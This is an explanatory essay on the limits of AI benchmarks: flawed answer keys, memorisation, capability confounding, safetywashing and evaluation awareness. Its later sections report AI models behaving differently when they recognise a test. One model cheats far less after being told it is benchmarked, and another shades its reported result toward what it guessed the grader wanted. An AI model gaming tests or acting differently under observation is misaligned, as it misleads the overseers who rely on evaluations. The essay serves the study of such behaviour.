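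Asadi and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from a small text-only model that they trained on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing an X-ray, it beat every frontier model on the held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that there was no image and that it should guess, so a check that includes this instruction can miss some of the clues.

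Another benchmark did better on this check, though its control was weak. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 2 of 85 visual puzzles at its lowest effort setting, whether or not it was given the image. With the image, it solved 9 at its highest setting. The test without images used the lowest setting, so it doesn't show what the model could work out from the text with more reasoning.

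Chandak and colleagues address this by removing the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model judges whether it matches the reference answer. On hard problems from MATH, the second model's judgments agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the written answers (0.97, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance), while multiple-choice marks reached only 0.26. Switching to written answers also changed the rankings of several models on other benchmarks. The method still requires a correct reference answer.

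### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Unlike a digit, which has one right label, a coding task has many right solutions, and the grader's hidden tests have to accept all of them and reject everything else. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

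In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't cover. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three because the original fix repaired all three.

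The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and a faulty grader is one reason for failing. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, where people have rechecked all 50,000 validation labels. Overall, 11.1% of the labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers missed, 61% were. Guo relates the two figures by

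θ = π × c / f

where π is the share of wrong labels overall, θ is their share among the images every classifier missed, f is the share of all images that every classifier missed, and c is the share of wrongly labelled images that every classifier missed. With f at 3.8%, c comes to about 21%. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives less than 2%. On SWE-bench Verified, the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited tasks are flawed too.

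OpenAI also looked for leakage. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced published fixes or the wording of some tasks. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't say how often this happened. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method had found fewer and milder cases.

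On SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken (27.4%), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks, so the estimate leaves out any flaws the filter missed.

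Some of the flaws help models. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was tests that check too little and so accept incomplete fixes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points to a score, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 10 points. It could have passed them through lenient tests, lucky guesses, memory, or finding the published fix during the run.

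### When passing the test requires memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One involved Django, a tool for building websites. The hidden tests for that task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1 and concluded that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

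On a task like this, the chance of passing is roughly

P(pass) = s × g

where s is the chance that the model repairs the fault, and g is the chance that it also uses the unstated detail. Suppose two models each have s = 0.9 on the 49 tasks with overly specific tests. One guesses the required detail 10% of the time, while the other gets it right 50% of the time because it remembers some of the published fixes. They will pass about 4 and 22 of these tasks. On the full benchmark, this gives the second model a lead of 3.5 points, more than half of the six-month improvement from 74.9% to 80.9%, although both models are equally good at repairing faults.

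A skilled model can make up for not having seen the answer if the grader is sound. But when the tests require a name that the task doesn't state, greater skill helps little, and the score increasingly measures exposure to the published code.

### Passing solutions that maintainers would reject

Code can also pass a test suite when the project's maintainers would reject it. In its March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 tasks and five models. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them.

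METR allowed for this strictness by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge for 34% of tasks gets 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automated ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 35 points below without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

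Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the fault or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to check. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer can normally revise a change after review.

METR also found much less evidence of overly strict tests than OpenAI did. Maintainers reviewed changes that the tests had rejected for 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of those issues. With so few issues, the 95% interval for that share runs from 0.7% to 18%, and METR hadn't chosen them at random. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted issues where the tests had rejected one. METR's count could be lower for that reason alone, because a model can fail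 an unfair test with a solution that is also wrong.

### Re-grading the physics benchmarks

Wrong answer keys can make strong models look weak. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six benchmarks. Among the three benchmarks written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose most on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, from a published 32.3% to 87.5% after the review. The two figures come from different tests:

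| | Published score | Score after review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 70 | 54 |
| Attempts averaged | 5 | 4 |
| Problem statements | Original | 19 of the 54 repaired |
| Reference answers | The benchmark's own | Worked out by the reviewers |
| Tested by | Artificial Analysis | Ansari and colleagues |

The physicists had the expertise to review only 56 of the 70 problems, and they dropped two that they couldn't repair. The benchmark's reference answers are not public, so the physicists derived their own.

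The choice of problems can't explain most of the difference. Before any repairs, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 problems under the new grading. The published score is equivalent to solving 22.6 of the 70 problems. Even if all of those were among the 56, the published score on those 56 would be only 40.4%. The remaining gap of at least 42 points must come from the reference answers, the grader, the tools or other conditions of the run.

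The new answers could also contain errors. Each problem had only one reviewer, who was allowed to use AI tools, so the reviewer and the tested model might have made the same mistake. Ansari and colleagues note that Anthropic obtained its own expert corrections to CritPt and reported a score of 88.4% for another model, Fable 5.1. That result supports the general finding, although Anthropic's test also differed in several ways.

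The comparison is cleaner on CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. The researchers used the same grader before and after the review, kept 49 of the 50 questions, and repaired 29 of them. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this is weaker evidence. The physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed repeatedly, and the researchers removed 86 that were faulty. The original score is equivalent to 95.5 correct answers out of 202, which would be 82% of the remaining 116, so removing questions could account for the whole rise. Reviewing only failures also misses cases where a wrong key or a lenient grader gave the model undeserved credit.

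Some of the errors were basic. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key listed the equivalent √6P/18. Another key listed −√2 as the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative, where the correct answer was 2 − √2. On four of the benchmarks, reviewers examined 250 answers marked wrong and blamed the question or key for 143, the grader for 95 and the model for 12. These judgments are uncertain, since two reviewers examining the same case initially agreed 71% of the time.

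### Wrong keys near the top of the scale

The Hoeffding bound applies to a model's agreement with the answer key, which is the same as its accuracy only if the key is right. Let w be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the other items, and m how often its answer matches a wrong key. Then

score = (1 − w) × a + w × m

Suppose that 25 of 500 keys are wrong, so w is 5%. Model A is right on 98% of the items with correct keys, and model B on 96%. If neither matches a wrong key, they score 93.1% and 91.2%, and a perfect model scores 95%. The ranking is still correct, but nearly three quarters of A's apparent mistakes are errors in the key. Now suppose B has memorised the published answers and matches half of the wrong keys. Its score rises to 93.7%, and it overtakes A.

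To overtake A, B has to match at least ten more of the wrong keys than A does. If A's true lead on the sound items were only half a point, three more would be enough. The same number of wrong keys is therefore more likely to change a ranking when the models' true scores are close.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten common test sets. In MNIST they confirmed 15 errors among 10,000 images. Those 15 errors hardly affect the score of the linear classifier, which made about 1,200 mistakes, but they could account for a fifth of the 70 mistakes made by the best neural network on the same early leaderboard. On ImageNet, correcting the labels left the ranking of models unchanged, but larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller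 ones because they had learned the same systematic errors from the training data.

Frontier models are now good enough at some language tasks that such errors matter. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify the intended meaning of a word, such as a river "bank" or a financial one. After professional lexicographers changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, the best model scored 95.6%, and the top three model families were statistically indistinguishable. Some of the remaining items may have no single right answer, since the lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hard ones.

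Errors can also spread between benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks that reused their items. Correcting errors makes old and new scores hard to compare, so a FrontierMath score means little without the version number. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of that benchmark's problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

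### Stronger systems find more of the flaws

Shortcuts and label errors can mislead someone testing a frontier system just as they can mislead someone testing a digit reader, and the same checks reveal them. But a check made with one model may not hold for a stronger one. In Ovcharov's tests, models that did better on the full questions also tended to do better with the question hidden, although two models account for most of that pattern. Verma saw something similar in ordinary classifiers, where the larger model scored higher on the original news collection but lost more than twice as much precision on unfamiliar topics as the smaller one. A benchmark that passed an options-only check with last year's models therefore needs a new check with the models now being compared.

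Stronger models also help auditors. OpenAI says current models can inspect tasks, tests and failed attempts at a depth that was too expensive until recently. But many audits start from failures, so they mostly find errors that lowered models' scores. To estimate how many keys are wrong across the benchmark, reviewers need a random sample that includes items the models passed. If they find five faulty items in a sample of 100, the 95% interval for the share of faulty items in the whole benchmark is about 2% to 11%, which is too wide to show whether a lead of a point or two near the top is real.

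## Inferring a broader ability from a correlated score

A fair test with a sound answer key measures how well a model does on tasks like the benchmark's. Readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model reasons well, can do research or is safe. People often support these broader claims by pointing out that models that score high on one benchmark also tend to score high on others. That correlation is across AI systems, whereas a shortcut is a link between cues and answers within one test.

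A correlation between two benchmark scores can mislead because a third factor may raise both. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better. Differences in training computation, release date and general capability can produce the same kind of correlation among AI models. A 2026 model will probably beat a 2023 model at chemistry, coding and almost anything else, so scores on two benchmarks may correlate even if their tasks have nothing else in common.

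### Holding general capability fixed

A partial correlation estimates how closely two benchmarks are related among models of equal capability. For benchmarks A and B and general capability G, it is

r(AB given G) = ( r(AB) − r(AG) × r(BG) ) / sqrt( (1 − r(AG)²) × (1 − r(BG)²) )

Suppose A correlates with capability at 0.9 and B at 0.8. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, between A and B. If the observed correlation is 0.72, the partial correlation between A and B with capability held fixed is zero. An observed correlation of 0.80 would give a partial correlation of 0.31. An observed correlation of 0.65 would give −0.27, meaning that models unusually good at A for their capability tend to be unusually bad at B.

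Researchers can't observe general capability directly, so they use stand-ins. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used release date as a stand-in for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. The first principal component, a weighted sum of the five scores, captured 90% of the total variation. After Krakauer removed the time trend, its share fell to 77% and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71.

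Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the number of parameters instead. Across 19 sets of reasoning tasks, holding model size fixed lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A good deal of correlation remains after either adjustment, but date and size are imperfect measures of capability, so some of what remains may still be due to capability.

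Calculating the general factor from the same benchmarks can also create the appearance of a trade-off between abilities. When Krakauer removed the first component from the five scores, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which is almost what arithmetic alone would produce. The first component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero. If one remainder is high, the others must be lower on average, and with five equally variable remainders the average correlation is −1/4.

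Confounding affects AI evaluations in the same way it affects fitted statistical models. If someone tested digit readers from several decades on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, the later ones would probably do better on both, and the same formula would apply.

### Few independent models

AI research has fewer independent cases than most sciences. A psychologist can recruit another 500 people, but only a few companies train frontier models, and each releases many related versions. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping internet text and that developers optimise for known benchmarks. Developers also train some models on the output of others, as with DeepSeek-R1-Distill. If a model picks up its teacher's strengths and weaknesses, it is not a fully independent data point.

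*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a September study of how well models propose scientific hypotheses, shows how much the choice of models can matter. In the "static" setting, a model reads a fixed set of papers and writes one hypothesis. In the "active" setting, it gets only the name of a research field and has to search the literature itself. Three models grade the hypotheses from 1 to 10. Two of the graders are also among the models tested, but excluding the grades they gave to their own model families hardly changed the results. Among 28 models, nearly all open-weight, those with higher static scores tended to gain more from searching (correlation 0.70).

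Those 28 models come from nine families, with nine models from the Qwen family alone. The 95% interval for the correlation would be 0.43 to 0.85 if all 28 models were independent, and 0.06 to 0.93 if each family counted as one model. Mo and colleagues resampled whole families and obtained an interval of 0.56 to 0.85, so similarity within families doesn't seem to have created the correlation, though intervals based on so few groups are often too narrow.

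Adding closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reduced the correlation. The first three rows below are the paper's results, and the other three come from applying the same calculation to its published scores.

| Models included | Number | Correlation between static score and gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 28 | 0.70 |
| With 30 closed models added | 58 | 0.31 |
| With five more frontier models added | 63 | 0.18 |
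| All models with static scores below 6.5 | 57 | 0.43 |
| Closed models only | 35 | 0.28 |
| Closed models with static scores below 6.5 | 29 | 0.67 |

Range restriction is a common reason for correlations to differ between groups. A correlation weakens when the models in a sample are similar in ability, because chance and specific skills then account for more of the differences between them. If the relationship is a straight line and the spread of one score shrinks to a fraction u of its former size, the correlation becomes

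r(narrow) = u × r / sqrt( 1 − r² + u² × r² )

Range restriction can weaken a correlation. For example, halving the spread of scores would lower a correlation of 0.73 to 0.47. But the additions to AgentIdeaBench widened the range of static scores from 3.80–5.32 to 3.80–6.90, so by this reasoning the correlation should be stronger in the larger group, not weaker.

A scoring ceiling fits the results better. The six models with static scores above 6.5 changed by between −0.27 and +0.25 points when they searched for themselves, while Claude Opus 4.8 started at 5.78 and gained a full point. The same graders gave award-winning papers, rewritten as hypotheses, an average of 7.71, so a model that starts at 6.9 can gain only about 0.8 points before it matches them. Mo and colleagues say they can't tell whether the scores hit a ceiling or the pattern really stops holding for frontier models, and they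 limit their main claim to the original 28 models.

The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation is still only 0.43 without those six models. The remaining closed models alone have a correlation of 0.67, almost the same as the original group. They have higher static scores (5.4 on average, against 4.7) but gain slightly less from searching (0.20 points, against 0.34). Combining the two groups therefore weakens the correlation found in each. Group membership is the confounder here, and it hides a correlation instead of creating one. The cutoff of 6.5 was chosen after seeing the scores, but no model scored between 6.18 and 6.55, so any cutoff in that gap gives the same result.

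### Safety scores that track capability

If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, this confounding lets a developer present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the practice that name and proposed a test for it. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used each model's score on the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variation, as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and the scores on each safety benchmark.

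Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench, which researchers had used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench looked much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They also cautioned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that measured only noise would also have a low correlation.

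A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, and a hospital would want to know that. The correlation only undermines the claim that the developer did something for safety beyond making the model more capable.

Wang, Han and colleagues repeated this kind of analysis for agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026). R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe, while AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm (correlation −0.64), suggesting a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.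 Even the result for all 18 was unstable, since leaving out one developer's models gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

Whether R-Judge tracks capability also depends on how one scores it. Its official score, F1, correlated with MMLU at 0.76. The share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, down from 0.85 in the first nine models tested. F1 is a questionable measure here, because it gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

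F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

π is 0.527 on R-Judge, so this strategy scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five had some ability to distinguish safe from unsafe records.

Wang and colleagues also calculated partial correlations that control for capability, as measured by MMLU and GPQA scores. The largest was 0.72, between AgentHarm and a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so it makes sense that their scores are correlated beyond what capability explains. None of the three safety benchmarks with enough data had a significant partial correlation with success on ordinary customer-service tasks. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.62, so it may have missed moderate ones.

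### Epoch AI's general capability factor

Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI warns that testing a wide range of models inflates some of these figures. For example, METR's benchmark of how long a task AI agents can complete includes models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

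Epoch AI combines the scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method places models and benchmarks on one scale. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp( −s × (C − D) ))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and s = 0.1, these two models would be expected to score 27% and 73%. Because the fit uses whatever scores exist, it can compare models that never took the same tests.

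A single capability score leaves some differences between models unexplained. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captured about half the variation in scores. The second was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. The first component's share isn't directly comparable with the 70.8% in *Safetywashing* or Krakauer's 90%, because the analyses used different models and benchmarks and Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores.

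Later results suggest that the second component reflected something real. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general index with its indexes for software engineering and mathematics. As of May 2026, Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general index predicted. The shortfall in mathematics seemed to be shrinking, and for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 it was within one point.

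Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on many tasks, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claude's uneven performance as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

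### What must be true to infer an ability

A score has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. This matters to regulators as well as buyers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models the European Union's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark makers defined abstract abilities, turned them into tasks and scored the results. It also includes a checklist for designing better benchmarks.

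Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the benchmark itself. They write the reasoning as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions and I for the conclusion. The scores and the assumptions together must imply the conclusion. Researchers should therefore state the conclusion precisely, list what it assumes, look for evidence on each assumption, and narrow the conclusion where the evidence is weak.

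If a model leads on a set of competition mathematics problems, we can conclude that it would also lead on new problems of the same kind, provided only that the set meets the conditions for a held-out test and the lead is too large to be chance. To conclude that the model is better at mathematics, we also need the problems to represent what we mean by mathematics, and other reasonable tests of mathematics to rank the models similarly. An engineering firm that chooses the model on this basis also assumes that the score reflects how serious the model's mistakes would be for its engineers.

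Comparing correlations can help researchers test such assumptions. Two tests of the same ability should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and more strongly than either does with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 families in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

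Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark was therefore weak evidence of reasoning in particular. Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often correlated only weakly even when they were meant to measure the same concept. In some cases, a shared question format or scoring method produced a stronger correlation than a shared concept did.

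BBQ, which tests whether stereotypes influence a model's answers to questions about short passages, was one of the clearest mismatches. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues report that it is often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial model releases. A developer could therefore appear to have reduced bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning. The other bias tests agree only weakly with each other and may measure different kinds of bias, which complicates this interpretation.

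A direct test of the assumed link is better evidence than a correlation between benchmarks. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured how strongly eight models associated certain Chilean surnames with high social status, then had the same models assess applicants whose records were identical except for the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned elite surnames a "high-status" probability 62 percentage points higher than common ones, but the surname made almost no difference to its decisions. For five of the eight models, the surname changed decisions by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation. These results are more informative than the correlation across models, which was 0.20 with a 95% interval of roughly −0.59 to 0.79.

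### How far one score predicts another

When benchmark scores share a strong common factor, a model's coding score helps predict its mathematics score, and averaging many benchmarks reduces the effect of any one faulty test. Some of the correlation remains among models of similar date or size, so it doesn't come only from comparing old models with new ones. The common factor may be all a reader needs to answer a broad question, such as whether this year's models are generally more capable than last year's.

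Predictions for a single model are much less precise. With a correlation of 0.73, knowing a model's score on one benchmark reduces the typical error in predicting its score on another by only about a third. Buyers most often have to choose among models of similar capability, where the correlation is usually lower and the prediction worse.

The common factor also makes it hard to tell what a benchmark measures. Almost any test that stronger models pass more often will correlate with established reasoning benchmarks, even if it requires no reasoning. To be evidence of a specific ability, a benchmark score has to predict something that general capability doesn't. For example, a new test of research ability should help predict which of two equally capable models will produce better research. There are so few independent developers that showing this may require more models than anyone can test.

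Prediction is even riskier when a developer trains for one particular benchmark. The correlation comes from models whose developers mostly tried to improve many abilities at once. In a deep world, training that raised one score by improving the underlying ability would raise the others too. In a contingent world, training might raise only the targeted score, and readers who relied on the old correlation would wrongly expect the others to rise. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill still follow the general factor. But it is hard to know which skills are unusual for a model without knowing what was in its training data.

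## Allowing for systems that recognise a test

A fitted regression gives the same prediction for the same inputs, whether an analyst is testing it or a hospital is using it. The same is true of the digit reader, whose weights are fixed. A language model's weights are also fixed, but its input is text, and the text of a test often differs from the text of real use. An exam-style question or an oddly convenient opportunity to cheat can be a sign of a test, and a frontier model may respond to that sign.

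Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's recognition, stated or implicit, that it is being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, stress that they use "aware" loosely and don't mean human awareness.

### What the score estimates

Let B be 1 if a model behaves in some way, such as cheating, and 0 if it doesn't. The two quantities that matter are

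T = E[B | inputs that look like a test]

U = E[B | inputs from real use]

A test score estimates how often a model cheats on tasks that look like tests, but the reader wants to know how often it cheats on real ones. Suppose the rates are 2% and 10%. Increasing the test from 500 items to 50,000 reduces the standard error from 0.6 percentage points to 0.06, but the estimate will still be about 8 points too low.

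Part of such a gap may arise because test tasks are harder than real ones or cover other subjects. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) isolates the rest by comparing behaviour on the same task with and without recognisable signs of a test. If the tasks are otherwise alike,

T − U = (r − u) × d

where r is the share of test runs in which the model recognises a test, u is the share of real uses that it mistakes for one, and d is the change in behaviour that recognition causes. A model that recognises every test does no harm to the score if d is zero.

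### Two comparisons that only partly fit

Distribution shift is the nearest idea in statistics, because the test items, like the tank photographs, are not a fair sample of the cases the reader cares about. The tank classifier relied on the weather because it correlated with the labels in the training photographs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar pneumonia classifier, which learned to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray. A language model, however, has learned about tests and graders in general, so it can respond to a sign of testing that never correlated with any particular answer in training. Its response can also depend on what the test seems to measure.

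The usual correction for distribution shift is to give more weight to test items that resemble real use. This also fails if the model can recognise every item as a test.

Abdelnabi and Salem compare evaluation awareness to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. The effect is easier to measure in models in one way, because researchers can run identical copies with and without a sign of testing, but can't erase a person's memory and repeat the experiment. It is harder to measure in another, because a social scientist can often watch people discreetly at their ordinary work, while an unreleased model has no ordinary work to watch.

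Evaluation awareness has no close counterpart in ordinary model fitting. It makes little sense to say that the digit reader recognises a test, because an image from MNIST and an image from a real envelope can have exactly the same pixels, and its training included nothing about tests.

### How well models tell tests from real use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 test runs and 333 real uses and asked which were which. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three developers of closed models did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues report that an earlier study by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on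 agent tasks.

Small differences between models may come from the method. Every model rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the writer accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. The choice of question also mattered, so for each model Li and colleagues selected up to five questions that best showed its ability.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found a sharper contrast when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own records. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations from OpenAI's traffic. In its reasoning, it cited obvious signs, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file named `solution.py`.

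These figures show what a model can recognise when asked, which is probably an upper limit on what it recognises unasked. In 1.2% and 26.8% of runs on two groups of alignment tests, which check for scheming and for cheating, GPT-5.2's reasoning included an unprompted statement that it was facing a test. Such statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations.

More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it was being tested.

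### What developers report

Anthropic left full results from a set of extreme scenarios out of its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often identified the scenarios as tests in its responses (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Anthropic also examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found internal signs of test recognition connected to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how those choices changed, or by how much. Readers therefore have information about r but still need d.

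A small experiment offers a first estimate of d. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, in an environment that tempts a model to cheat. One added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line | Change (points) |
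|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 |

Without the line announcing the test, the newer model cheats 23 points less often than the older one. With it, the difference is 46 points, so including the line would double the apparent progress. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one environment, and most tests don't include such a blunt announcement.

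### Kimi K3 and the missing grader

A model may also reason about a test when nothing in the task mentions one. In July 2026 the biology software company LatchBio published *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, based on 2,544 runs of Moonshot's model on biology benchmarks. The company searched the model's reasoning for phrases about a grader, a reference solution or how the test was made. It found them in 61% of K3's runs, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10% to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models and none for Grok 4.5.

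LatchBio compared two kinds of task in one benchmark to find out whether its own wording was responsible. Some tasks asked for an answer in a file named `eval_answer.json`, while others did not mention evaluation or grading. K3 referred to the evaluation in 26% of runs on the first kind and 29% on the second, so the wording made little difference. K3 often reasoned about a grader that the task had not mentioned. However, the second kind still asked the model to write "finished" to a file, and K3 sometimes treated that as a sign of a test.

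The counts are rough because phrases such as "reference implementation" also occur in ordinary technical reasoning, and other models may recognise tests without saying so, as LatchBio acknowledges.

Runs with such references tended to score lower and used about four times as many tokens. Harder problems could explain both, since they lead to longer reasoning with more chances to mention a grader. But in some cases, thinking about the grader seems to have changed the answer. In one, K3 calculated 17.49 for its top result but reported 17.45, the value for the answer it thought the test's designer had in mind.

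### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this kind of influence. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't reveal this if the grader rewards what the user wants, because a model that serves the grader then behaves the same as one that serves the user.

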